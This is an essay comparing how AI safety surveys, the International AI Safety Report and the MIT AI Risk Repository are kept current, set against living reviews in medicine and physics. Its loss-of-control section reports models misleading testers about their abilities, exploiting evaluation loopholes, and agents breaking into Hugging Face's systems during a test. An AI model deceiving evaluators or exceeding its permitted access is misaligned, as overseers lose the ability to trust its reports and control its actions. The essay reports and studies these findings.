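| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Advanced agents converge on goals such as self-preservation | 8 |
| A contained system might escape | 8 |
| The other seven problems together | 20 |

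A low number of agendas for a problem does not necessarily mean there is a gap worth filling. The review lists none for the problem that any plan able to prevent catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand. But the 2024 editors had already explained that this problem lay largely outside the review's scope, so the zero is little evidence of whether anyone works on it.

The tags also fit some research better than others. The 2024 editors gave capability evaluations no tag because they saw them as a way to gauge risk, and they noted that iterative alignment calls the whole framing into question. "Guaranteed-safe AI", the approach Dalrymple himself works on, has five tags while the agendas average fewer than two, as one would expect when a problem list comes from someone with a solution in mind.

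The editors also choose the criticisms, which they found through Google Scholar, manual searching and links between LessWrong posts. They say their coverage is probably severely lacking, and many 2024 entries list "not found" under criticisms. The editors are less likely to find criticism from outside the forums or from people who reject the field's assumptions. Their own opinions are easier to spot, such as their statement that Chinese AI companies often don't attempt to be safe.

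A postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a different taxonomy of the field on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. He calls it a rough attempt, probably biased towards the areas he knows best. It has 31 topics in eight groups, sorted mostly by kind of problem or technique, with a line or two on each topic. It includes privacy, model theft and watermarking (marking a model's output or weights to prove where they came from), while the Shallow Review excludes security.

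The Shallow Review is far more detailed on deception. It has separate entries for lie detectors and for evaluations of deception, scheming and sandbagging (hiding abilities during tests). In the CHAI researcher's list, deceptive alignment is one example under one topic. His list contains no papers, people or staff estimates, so much less of it can go out of date, but it is also much less useful for finding out what happened last year. One reader made a companion spreadsheet, hoping others would add pointers for each topic.

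### Odd filings and corrections

The website's entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists ten people, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Only three of them wrote any of the entry's three listed outputs, and the list leaves out Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, who co-wrote the December announcement. Many of the names probably belong to the catch-all entry "Other interpretability", whose description mentions propositional interpretability, a subject Chalmers has written about. That description also gives "agentic interpretability" as an example of what the catch-all covers, but a paper on that subject is one of the three outputs listed under *Pragmatic interpretability*.

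Work like O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, which keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, fits under "Data filtering", "Capability removal" and "Harm reduction for open weights". The editors let papers appear in several entries, but a newcomer who finds only one of these three will underestimate how much work there is on the topic.

An edition can also repeat an earlier edition's guess as fact. The 2024 entry on capability evaluations gave their public funding as "Tens of millions?" The 2025 entry "Other evals" refers to the "tens of millions" budgets for evaluation, without the question mark or a source.

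Commenters have caught other mistakes:

- In 2023 a researcher wrote that the review had the wrong funder for his project and had filed it under the wrong agenda. The project now appears under "Understanding optimisation".
- In 2024 Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, noticed that his agenda had vanished from the new edition. The editors put it back.
- Alex Altair corrected the target case and the problem tag that the 2024 edition gave his theoretical work, and asked for its new name, Dovetail. The entry now has all three changes.

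The most worrying correction came in 2025. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that works on neglected alignment ideas, reported that the three outputs listed for its agenda had working links but titles that matched no real paper or post. The review also listed a criticism of the agenda that did not exist, with a placeholder for its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. When another reader asked how much AI assistance had gone into the post, the team replied that it had written the review entirely itself, and pointed to its notes on how it used models. According to those notes, a model extracted details such as titles from the links. This could have caused the wrong titles, but it doesn't obviously explain the invented criticism.

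Researchers check the review's entries on their own work, so they tend to catch errors in names, funders and categories. They have less reason to report an entry that is too favorable.

### Breadth against depth

In the comments on the 2023 edition, a researcher who had written about three opinionated assessments of other people's alignment agendas said that each took something like 100 hours, just to state clearly why he disagreed. The Shallow Review spends one or two hours on each agenda, which is enough for a summary, some names and a list of links. At that rate, the 74 agendas of 2025 took up to about 150 hours, not counting the search. Spending 100 hours on each would take one person more than three years of full-time work, and the review would be out of date before it was finished.

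The same researcher thought that deep reviews serve a different purpose and that nobody should avoid writing one because shallow reviews exist. Few people write deep reviews, though, and the Shallow Review doesn't replace them. It has no journal-style peer review, and the 2024 editors declined to comment on quality. They also reported a complaint that the list's length misleads people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. They didn't think this was a reason to stop, but warned readers that activity is not the same as progress.

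A newcomer can use the list to find an agenda, read two or three of its outputs and every criticism, and then look for a full survey of that subject. For instance, the 2024 entry on mechanistic interpretability links to Bereska and Gavves's review. Anyone citing a title, funder or staff estimate from the list should first check it at its source.

The review's other weakness is that it depends on a few people. Gavin has led the series from the start, and its methods have changed each time with the team's time and money. The team expects the field to grow until a hand-made list this detailed no longer makes sense, even with help from language models. After the 2025 edition, a team member wrote that they were thinking of updating the review in real time instead of once a year, and would discuss it "once we've recovered". Judging by the earlier editions, a 2026 edition would not be due until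 November or December.

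## Funded publications with planned updates: the International AI Safety Report and the AI Risk Repository

The next edition of the Shallow Review depends on a few people having the energy to start it, but two other publications have institutional backing and planned updates. The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence on the risks of advanced AI for the governments that commissioned it in 2023. The AI Risk Repository, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a database of risks that its team collects from other people's lists. The Report's facts have stayed within a few months of the newest research, but its judgements have changed more slowly. The Repository's entries have more than doubled, while its categories have barely changed.

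### Who writes the Report and who reviews it

In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the advisers on "Foundational Challenges", chairs the work and has ultimate responsibility for it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, provides most of the secretariat, and Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works, provides the rest. The latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 secretariat staff. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were its lead writers, working with 31 others.

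Specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to a panel of government nominees, to senior advisers such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from charities, research groups and companies. For 2026, the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The panel gives technical feedback but does not endorse any policy. The writers decide which comments to accept.

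For the January 2025 report, 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a panel member. The American nominee worked at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 panel has nominees from all of those countries except the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Many American academics still wrote for the 2026 report or advised on it.

Bengio thanked the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence. The report's funding is less secure. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) promised to provide the secretariat until the countries involved agreed on a long-term international home. A year later the same two bodies were still running the secretariat.

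### Why a yearly report needed updates

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024) came out as an interim version in May 2024, after about six months' work. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025), was already partly out of date when it was published in late January 2025. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's on several of the hardest tests. Bengio added a note at the front, admitting that he was among the experts who had thought one of these results out of reach. He asked readers to bear the new capabilities in mind when they read the risk assessments, which did not take them into account.

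Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that they were adding shorter "Key Updates" between full editions because important changes can happen within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly publication.

| Date | Publication | Subject | Writers besides the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards | 17 |
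| January 2025 | First full report | The same, with more on open models | 30 |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | Capabilities and what they mean for risks | 18 |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Safeguards and risk management | 13 |
| February 2026 | Second full report | Capabilities, "emerging risks" and risk management | 33 |

The updates can include new findings quickly. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered a poisoned-training-data experiment from that year that had made an assumption in "Foundational Challenges" out of date.

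The speed may mean less review. The November update names three outside commentators in its acknowledgements, while the 2026 report lists 18 companies and dozens of other organisations as reviewers. But the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) credits four Australian organisations as contributors, so the November update probably had more review than its acknowledgements suggest.

Only 13 of the 33 writers of the 2026 report had also written for the 2025 one. This turnover brings in new opinions, but it makes the Report less of a continuous record by one group than the Shallow Review is.

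The latest full edition of the International AI Safety Report is from February 2026. The British government has marked the 2025 report as withdrawn on its website because the series has moved to its own site, not because the report was retracted.

### One figure through the editions

The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete is worth tracking because it changes quickly and is relevant to several risks.

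| Publication | Figure | Measure | Age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Nearly 40% of 77 tasks, about the same as people limited to 30 minutes for each | Share of a fixed set of tasks | At least eight weeks |
| October 2025 | Over 2 hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier | Tasks completed half the time | Probably about two months |
| February 2026 | About half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier | Tasks completed "reliably" | No date given with the figure |

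The two-month estimate for October is an inference from other test results in the same update, which run to August 2025.

The last two figures use different measures, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that AI agents got much worse over the winter. The October figure is a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. A model that must succeed more often can only manage shorter tasks. Each figure is reasonable by itself, and "reliably" is arguably the more useful standard for a minister. But the headline lists don't use the same measure throughout, so anyone using them to track progress has to check the measure every time.

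On the October measure, the figure was already out of date when the February report came out. Five days earlier, METR, the research organisation that produces the time horizons, had published *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. METR later corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). The correction lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, which would still leave Opus 4.5 above four hours.

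*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that METR's test tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. So as of October 2026 nobody has a reliable current figure, only a lower bound several times the figure of a year earlier.

The "half an hour" figure dates from February, eight months ago. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time of METR's stricter 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months. If "reliably" means roughly 80 per cent and the trend has held, the projected figure is now nearly two hours.

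According to Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), a separate UN scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, reported in July 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. A rate like this goes out of date more slowly than a task length, because readers can use it to roughly update an old figure. But the range is wide, since over a year task length would grow eightfold if it doubled every four months and a little over threefold if it doubled every seven.

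Old figures also keep circulating after newer ones exist. The February report said that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard about the report's presentation at Daystar University, repeats that number as current. By July, the UN panel's count was over a billion weekly users of conversational AI, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The two counts may not cover exactly the same products.

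### One judgement through the editions

The judgement to follow is how seriously to take loss of control, meaning that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control.

In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues reported broad agreement that current AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. In January 2025, they kept this position and added that researchers had seen modest further progress towards the abilities that loss of control would probably require, such as finding ways to evade human oversight.

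The October 2025 update added evidence without changing this position much. Bengio and colleagues described a few studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled the testers about their abilities or aims. They stressed that the evidence came mostly from laboratories and might not apply to real use.

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that models now distinguished tests from real use more often and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This weakens the earlier expert consensus that current systems lacked such capabilities, because that consensus rested partly on tests not having found them.

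The largest change came from outside the series. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. In September, the UN panel published a report on AI agents. In Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

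Part of the rise in alarm from the Report to the UN panel's document comes from a change in how loss of control is defined. The Report's 2025 definition requires that people have "no clear path to regaining control", while the UN panel's requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The Hugging Face attack ended, so it would not count as loss of control under the stricter definition, but it comes much closer to meeting the looser one. The two bodies also share a chair, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

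Updates therefore changed the Report's interpretation gradually, and the sharpest revision followed an incident. Its judgement about the pace of progress hardly changed. In January 2025 the Report said that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. In February 2026 it said that by 2030 progress might slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A forecast that covers every outcome can't go out of date, but it gives readers little to plan with. The 2026 edition tries to help by adding scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict.

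### What the Report leaves out

The Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, because it had advanced especially fast and its risks had received less study. The Report does not assess the technology's benefits or recommend policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting may leave people unprotected, but it does not say which error is worse. This restraint probably helps to keep governments with very different policies on one panel, and it also means that supporters and opponents of a given law can both cite the Report.

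The 2026 report narrowed the subject again, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It has sections on eight kinds of risk, down from 13 in the January 2025 report. Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental harm, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research all lost their own sections, while risks to human autonomy gained one. The narrower scope was meant to avoid overlap with the UN panel, whose remit is broader. Although the series is still being updated, its fullest treatment of privacy or bias now dates from December 2024.

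The three main headings have changed much less. Every full edition since May 2024 has sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Disagreements between the contributors have become harder to find. The interim report had a section called "Differing views", but the contents lists of the two full reports show no such section. The reports state that contributors still disagree on several questions, but they present the disagreement as ranges of expert opinion without names. The disclaimers also state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of anyone involved, including the chair, who is responsible for it. As with the 42-author paper, readers can't tell which experts think loss of control is likely.

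### An objection from system safety

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by Roel Dobbe, responds to the first full report from the perspective of system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. Dobbe finds much of the report informative but objects that its chapter on reducing risk deals mainly with technical methods. He also argues that reliability is not the same as safety. For example, a system that screens benefit claims could apply its rules without error and still harm people because the rules are bad, a problem that better training methods would not fix.

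The objection is fair to the January 2025 edition, whose chapter on the subject was titled "Technical approaches to risk management". One could defend this scope as a deliberate choice, but governments read the Report for advice on risk in general. The 2026 edition comes closer to what Dobbe wanted. Its chapter is called "Risk management" and has sections on institutional challenges and on helping society withstand harm. Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer of that edition, but other reviewers may have asked for the same changes, so his paper may not have caused them.

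### A database built from other people's lists

By 2024, researchers, companies and governments had published dozens of lists of AI risks, which overlapped in content but used different vocabularies. For the first release of *The AI Risk Repository* in August 2024, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for publications that classify AI risks, then followed citations and consulted experts to find more. They kept 43 publications and extracted 777 risks from them, each in its original wording.

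The team classifies each entry in two ways. The causal classification records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain classification records the subject, under seven headings:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
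- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The first release divided the domains into 23 subdomains. Fraud using a cloned voice would go under human, intentional and after deployment, in the malicious actors domain. A chatbot inventing a drug dose would go under AI, unintentional and after deployment, in the misinformation domain. The team built both schemes by trying to fit the collected risks into an existing classification and changing it where they didn't fit.

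Updates mainly add new source publications and the risks extracted from them. By spring 2025 the database held more than 1,600 risks from 65 publications, and by the end of the year more than 1,700 from 74. The seven domains stayed the same, and the team added one subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI agents interact, bringing the total to 24. The number of risks has more than doubled since the first release, but the categories have changed little, partly because they are broad enough to fit almost any new risk.

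The Repository's 1,700 entries describe far fewer than 1,700 different risks, because a risk that appears in 30 publications produces about 30 entries. The count also depends on how finely each source divides its subject. The original 43 publications supplied 18 risks each on average, and the next 22 supplied about 37 each. A large number of entries does not mean that a risk is likely or severe. The Repository records what people have listed and does not judge likelihood or severity, so it contains little interpretation that could go out of date.

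The AI Risk Repository article appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, and its latest preprint version is from March of that year, 19 months after the first. Such a delay would be a reason for caution with an ordinary survey, but it matters less here because the article mainly explains the method, and the database entries can change without waiting for the journal.

### What each can keep current

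The staff lists roughly indicate how much more work the Report takes than the Repository. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 Report, and 14 people ran its secretariat, while the Repository paper has ten authors. A few trained people can add a source to the Repository by reading it and classifying its entries. Revising the Report requires weighing studies that disagree and taking the result through several rounds of review. Most survey authors have no funding for either kind of work.

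The Repository needs no new category for the Hugging Face attack, because it already has subdomains for systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones and for interacting agents. But nothing about the attack will enter the database until someone publishes a list of risks that covers it, and even then the entry won't show whether loss of control has become more likely. The Report could address that question, but not until its next publication. In 2025 the first update came about nine months after the full report, and a similar gap this time would put the next update in November 2026, four months after the attack.

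The two projects also overlap in authorship with each other and with surveys in earlier sections. Stephen Casper co-authored the Repository, wrote for both full editions of the Report, and contributed to the open-problems review of interpretability and to "Foundational Challenges". If all four describe a problem in similar terms, that is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources.

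The Report and the Repository can still fill some of each other's gaps. The 2026 Report has no section on privacy, but the Repository still has a domain for it and still adds entries. A newcomer interested in privacy can use these entries to find recent publications, and the January 2025 Report explains the evidence on the subject up to the end of 2024.

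## Living reviews in medicine and physics

The International AI Safety Report and the AI Risk Repository have staff who revise them at intervals. In 2014 medical researchers proposed a more demanding format, the living review, whose authors keep searching for new studies for as long as the question matters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, teams started dozens of living reviews but never updated most of them. Particle physicists have kept a living review running with far less labour, but it is a sorted list of papers that doesn't describe their findings.

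### How a living systematic review works

Under Cochrane's (2019) guidance for its authors, any systematic review can become a living review and later stop being one. The team judges and combines studies with the same methods, but also commits publicly, in advance, to how often it will search for new studies and when one will change the published text.

Cochrane reserves living reviews for questions where decision-makers need an answer, existing evidence leaves that answer uncertain, and upcoming studies could change the conclusions. Reviewers can often learn of these studies in advance because medical researchers register their trials in public databases before finishing them.

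The team then writes a protocol that fixes the question and the rules for including studies. In *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) describe the protocol for their own review of what proportion of people infected with the COVID-19 virus never develop symptoms. The review included only studies that had recorded people's symptoms at the start and end of a follow-up period. Without that rule, it would have counted people who felt well on the day of the test but fell ill a few days later as never developing symptoms.

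A team can narrow its question later without redoing the search, but broadening it means searching the old literature again with new terms. Heron and colleagues narrowed their question after the third version, dropping small studies of single families and studies of hospital patients, who were more likely to have symptoms.

Cochrane asks for a search every month and for at least two people to screen the results. Screening takes most of the labour. In five searches between March 2020 and July 2021, Heron and colleagues screened 89, 230, 688, 4,213 and 3,018 records. The core team of seven could not keep up, so it recruited and trained 20 volunteers, who each promised at least three hours a month. The team kept 146 studies from more than 8,200 records.

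The protocol also sets out when the team will publish a new version. This can be on a fixed schedule, or only when new evidence is likely to change the conclusions. For example, a review might have combined five small trials of a drug and found its effect on deaths uncertain. A sixth trial with 30 patients would barely change the estimate, so the team can tell readers about it and wait. A trial with 5,000 patients might settle the question, so the team recalculates the estimate and publishes a new version.

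Recalculating the result each time data are added raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, one test at the usual 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, while testing the accumulated data after each of five equal additions has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one. Some living reviews use statistical methods that correct for this.

Each new version of a living review should show readers what has changed. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) provides a reporting checklist for this. Authors should put "living" and a version number in the title, state their search schedule, list the studies they have added, and explain any change of method. If nothing changed, they should say so. They should also list each version's authors and funders separately, since teams change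 over the years. Between versions, a short status notice should tell readers whether the team is still working and whether it has found new studies.

The last step is retirement, when the team stops updating the review. It may do so because the answer has become certain, new studies have stopped appearing, or nobody needs the answer any more. Akl and colleagues ask authors to plan for retirement from the start and to announce it, because readers otherwise can't tell an abandoned review from one that is being kept current.

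### What happened during the pandemic

COVID-19 seemed the ideal subject for living reviews. Doctors needed answers urgently, and researchers were publishing around 14,500 articles on the disease each month by 2021.

*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) covers all 25 living reviews on the disease that Cochrane had published by June 2023. Thirteen had received no updates, eight had received one, and only four had received more. Six included a commitment to update every four to six months, and one of them kept to that schedule.

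Reviews outside Cochrane were less likely to be updated. Heron and colleagues found 97 reviews of COVID-19 with "living systematic review" in their titles, up to November 2022, and reported updates for 34 of them, or 35 per cent. De Silva and colleagues compare their own figure of 48 per cent with two other counts, in which about a quarter of 64 COVID-19 reviews and 38 per cent of 213 living reviews on all subjects had an update.

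Heron and colleagues' table of reviews by date gives a total of 34 updated reviews, but the counts below it add up to 40. Also, 23 of the 97 reviews first appeared in 2022, so their authors had had less than a year to update them. Of the 74 older reviews, the table shows updates for 35, nearly half.

*The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) gives a more favourable picture. It covers 76 reviews found by April 2021, about a third of them on subjects other than COVID-19. The median number of versions was two, but the average was 3.7 because a few teams published very often, one of them 19 times. Overall, it seems that between half and three quarters of the pandemic's living reviews were never updated, and that a few teams did most of the updating.

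A review that isn't updated is out of date only if new evidence has appeared. De Silva and colleagues checked 16 Cochrane reviews of treatment or prevention against a list of trials maintained by the Australian COVID-19 guidelines team. Of 241 relevant trials, 119 were missing from the reviews. Most of the missing trials (69) came out after the latest version of the review. Another 49 came out between a version's submission and its publication, so the authors could not have included them before submitting. Cochrane's editors had become slower. They published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, and none of the 13 submitted later.

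It is less clear whether the missing trials would have changed any conclusions. The authors whom De Silva and colleagues interviewed mostly believed that their conclusions still held, but nobody recalculated the results to check. Of the 12 reviews that were updated, six reported changed conclusions, two reported no change, and four did not say. The conclusions of the neglected reviews may have been less likely to change, because authors tend to update when they expect a change.

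Interviews with six people, who between them had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews, suggest why authors stopped updating them. In 2020 they had been willing to drop other work. Then clinics reopened, normal duties returned and special funding ended, and the review became one task among many. Weak studies also piled up faster than good ones, especially on diagnostic tests. One team retired its review because the new papers repeated the old mistakes and added nothing it could report.

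Some authors had good reasons to stop updating their reviews, for instance because a treatment had gone out of use, but they had no way to tell anyone. One complained that on the Cochrane Library's website "there is no way to show that, and nobody knows what we are thinking". In June 2023, 20 of the 25 reviews still carried the living label. Only the team reviewing the antiviral drug Paxlovid showed readers the evidence that had appeared since publication, which it listed in a public spreadsheet. None of the reviews in *The life and death of living systematic reviews* had a retirement notice.

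Two of the three researchers behind the Cochrane study, Tari Turner and Steve McDonald, had helped write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews and say they believe in the idea. Their results are more credible because they go against the researchers' own interest. When Cochrane evaluated its pilot projects before the pandemic, participants were already worried about the unending workload and the lack of long-term resources.

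Living reviews can work. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* describes a Cochrane review whose team searched every month for two years and published three full updates in that time. The paper recommends publishing the results of each monthly search so that readers can see the work going on between versions. One team's report of its own success doesn't show how living reviews usually fare, but it does show that their failures during the pandemic were not due to the method alone.

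### A list that anyone can extend

Living reviews in medicine help readers learn whether a treatment works. Physicists who use machine learning needed one to keep track of which papers existed, because the methods were spreading through particle physics too fast to follow easily. In *A Living Review of Machine Learning for Particle Physics*, Feickert and Nachman (2021) describe the "nearly comprehensive list of citations" they built on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and track changes to it.

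The list sorts papers by task, such as classification (telling one kind of particle event from another), generation (producing simulated data) and anomaly detection (spotting events that no theory predicted). A paper can appear under several headings. Each heading has a short description, and ordinary review articles are listed separately.

Anyone can propose an addition by editing the file and sending the maintainers a pull request, a proposed change on GitHub that they can accept or refuse. Software then checks the file and rebuilds the web page, a PDF and a file of references that physicists can load into their own papers. Feickert and Nachman ask people to look at the list again before posting a preprint, in case something new has appeared. This gives contributors a selfish reason to take part, since colleagues who copy references from the list will cite the papers on it.

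The list contains no findings. Feickert and Nachman write that including a paper does not mean they endorse its content, and they leave its evaluation to peer review and the community. A newcomer can learn from the list that many people work on anomaly detection, but not whether any of their methods beats the older ones.

This omission makes the list easy to maintain. Someone who adds a paper only has to decide where it belongs and type in the reference. The other entries stay the same, whereas a new trial in a medical review can change the pooled estimate, the charts, the conclusion and the abstract. When Adnan Ghribi, a physicist at the GANIL accelerator laboratory in France, wrote about the list in October 2025, it had been running for more than four years, and physicists had copied its method for a separate list on particle accelerators.

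### An automatic list for accelerator physics

Feickert and Nachman hoped to automate part of the daily work but doubted that software could do all of it, because the field and its boundaries keep changing. Ghribi (2025), in *A Living Review Pipeline for AI/ML Applications in Accelerator Physics*, tried to automate the whole process for papers that apply machine learning to particle accelerators.

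His software collects records from databases including arXiv, OpenAlex and InspireHEP, a catalogue of particle-physics literature. It merges duplicates by comparing identifiers and titles. A small language model then turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The software measures how close each paper comes to three reference texts, one about accelerators, one about machine learning and one about unrelated subjects such as particle detectors. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two that have nothing in common. A paper *p* stays in if

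*s*(accelerator, *p*) ≥ 0.13, *s*(machine learning, *p*) ≥ 0.18, and *s*(accelerator, *p*) > *s*(unrelated, *p*).

Ghribi chose the two thresholds by trial. The software then removes papers that mention forbidden words, such as "earthquake" or "FPGA", a kind of computer chip that engineers also call an accelerator. Finally, it assigns the remaining papers to categories, mostly by matching keywords.

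A run of the software covering 2000 to 2025 left 244 papers. Ghribi writes in the abstract that the software reduces about 12,000 papers a month to the 2 per cent that are relevant, which would be about 240 a month. But the whole collection is roughly that size, and the busiest month he mentions had 14 papers, so the 12,000 probably came from one complete run.

Ghribi acknowledges several kinds of error. Fixed thresholds sometimes drop relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. Two of the databases dominate, and merging duplicates tends to remove preprints. Many records lack an abstract, so the model has little text to use.

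Ghribi's results have other weaknesses. The software put 183 of the 244 papers under "Novel Applications", so its largest category gives little help to readers browsing by subject. The filter's forbidden words include "Higgs", so it could exclude a paper about tuning a collider meant to produce Higgs bosons. Ghribi says that the filter is precise, but he leaves a comparison with experts' choices for future work, so nobody yet knows how many papers it misses. His reference list also credits the particle-physics review to Daniel Guest and Kyle Cranmer instead of Feickert and Nachman, though a person could have made that mistake as easily as software.

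### Perpetual reviews and the problem of credit

The idea of continually rewriting ordinary survey articles is older than both physics projects, neither of which requires anyone to keep rewriting an argument. *A proposal for regularly updated review/survey articles* (Mobley and Zuckerman, 2015) called for "perpetual reviews", which authors would revise regularly in journals or in new kinds of outlet. It appealed partly to authors' self-interest, since writing a survey takes a great deal of effort and updating it preserves the value of that work. Electronic publication also frees authors from page limits, so they can explain technical points that a short article has to skip.

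Mobley and Zuckerman, who both simulate molecules on computers, later helped to found a journal on this model, the *Living Journal of Computational Molecular Science*. Each article has a version number in its title, and authors keep their working text on GitHub, where readers can suggest corrections. Readers can see which version they have, and authors get a new version to cite when they revise, but they still have to find the time to do it.

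Time and credit were the main obstacles for the computing researchers whom Fok and colleagues interviewed. The team invited the corresponding author for each of 128 surveys, published one to three years earlier in *ACM Computing Surveys* or at two conferences on how people use computers. Eleven agreed to an hour's interview, of whom seven were doctoral students, three were assistant professors and one was a research engineer.

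The interviewees described trouble at every stage of writing a survey, and much of it would return with each update:

- **Search.** In new areas people had not settled on a vocabulary, so it was hard to know what to search for. Two authors had no search method at all and used papers they had collected over the years.
- **Selection.** The same work often turned up as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. One author also tried to drop papers that he suspected of reusing an earlier prototype, and called this more an art than an algorithm.
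- **Organisation.** Sorting hundreds of papers into categories usually took longest. Adding one category late meant rereading every paper to see whether it belonged there.
- **Interpretation.** One author could summarise the papers but could not tell where the field would be in five years until he had talked to other researchers.

Few of these decisions appear in the published article. A second team that wanted to update the survey would have to guess how the first team chose its papers, and even the first team may have forgotten.

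The interviewees thought up-to-date surveys were valuable, but they called continual updating unmanageable. One new paper can require changes to the counts in a table, the charts, the text and the conclusions, and one author said he would rather save up papers and add them in bulk. Teams also dissolve, and authors lose the friends and colleagues who used to pass on papers. Above all, universities reward the first publication. Interviewees saw a survey's impact as tied to that moment, however many people went on using it, so an update would take months and earn them no credit. The only updates they had made were before publication, when peer reviewers demanded them or the interviewees feared they would.

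They were willing to give some of the work to software, depending on the kind of update.

| Kind of update | Work for software | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Extracting data, recounting totals, recalculating statistics | The authors can check the result |
| Structure | A first pass at screening and sorting papers | A person looks for what it missed |
| Interpretation | Pointing out trends the authors may have overlooked | Suggestions only |

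One interviewee noted that it is much easier to spot an irrelevant paper in a list than to notice a missing one. Ghribi's test has not yet measured how many relevant papers are missed. Another interviewee worried that a survey designed to be updated by software would be dull, and said that papers "are written to be fun".

The study is small, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part. Those who did may have cared more than most about their surveys, in which case the real reluctance to update is even greater than the study found. All of them were in the United States or Canada. None of their surveys was a living one, so they were mostly describing updates they could imagine. This may explain why they expected their categories to last for years, while several said in the same interviews that large language models would force them to add sections or reorganise the survey around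 the models' arrival.

Besides credit, a legal requirement can be an incentive to update a review. Fok and colleagues mention that United States law requires an updated summary of climate science every four years, and that the latest involved more than 500 authors. The requirement brings people and money to the work. The International AI Safety Report has something similar in its government commission, though no statute requires it.

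### Trying the methods on AI safety

AI safety as a whole seems to meet Cochrane's three conditions for a living review. Governments need answers, the evidence is uncertain, and new results arrive every week. But Cochrane applies the conditions to one question at a time, and most AI safety surveys don't focus on a single question.

A living review could work for a narrow question, such as whether classifiers built on sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests better than ordinary probes do. Its protocol could admit any study that compares the two on the same model and data, including blog posts from AI labs, where some of the best evidence appears. The review team could search for new studies every month and publish a new version whenever the overall ranking changed.

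A team keeping a living review of AI safety research would still have a harder job than a medical team. Few AI safety researchers register experiments in advance, so the team could not anticipate new results. It would also have to decide whether a comparison on a model from 2024 applies to a model from 2026. Medicine had this problem during the pandemic too, when new variants of the virus changed what older studies meant, but an AI laboratory can replace its main model several times in a year. The review's question might also stop mattering. After Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025, a team reviewing work on them would have had to ask whether its readers still needed the answer.

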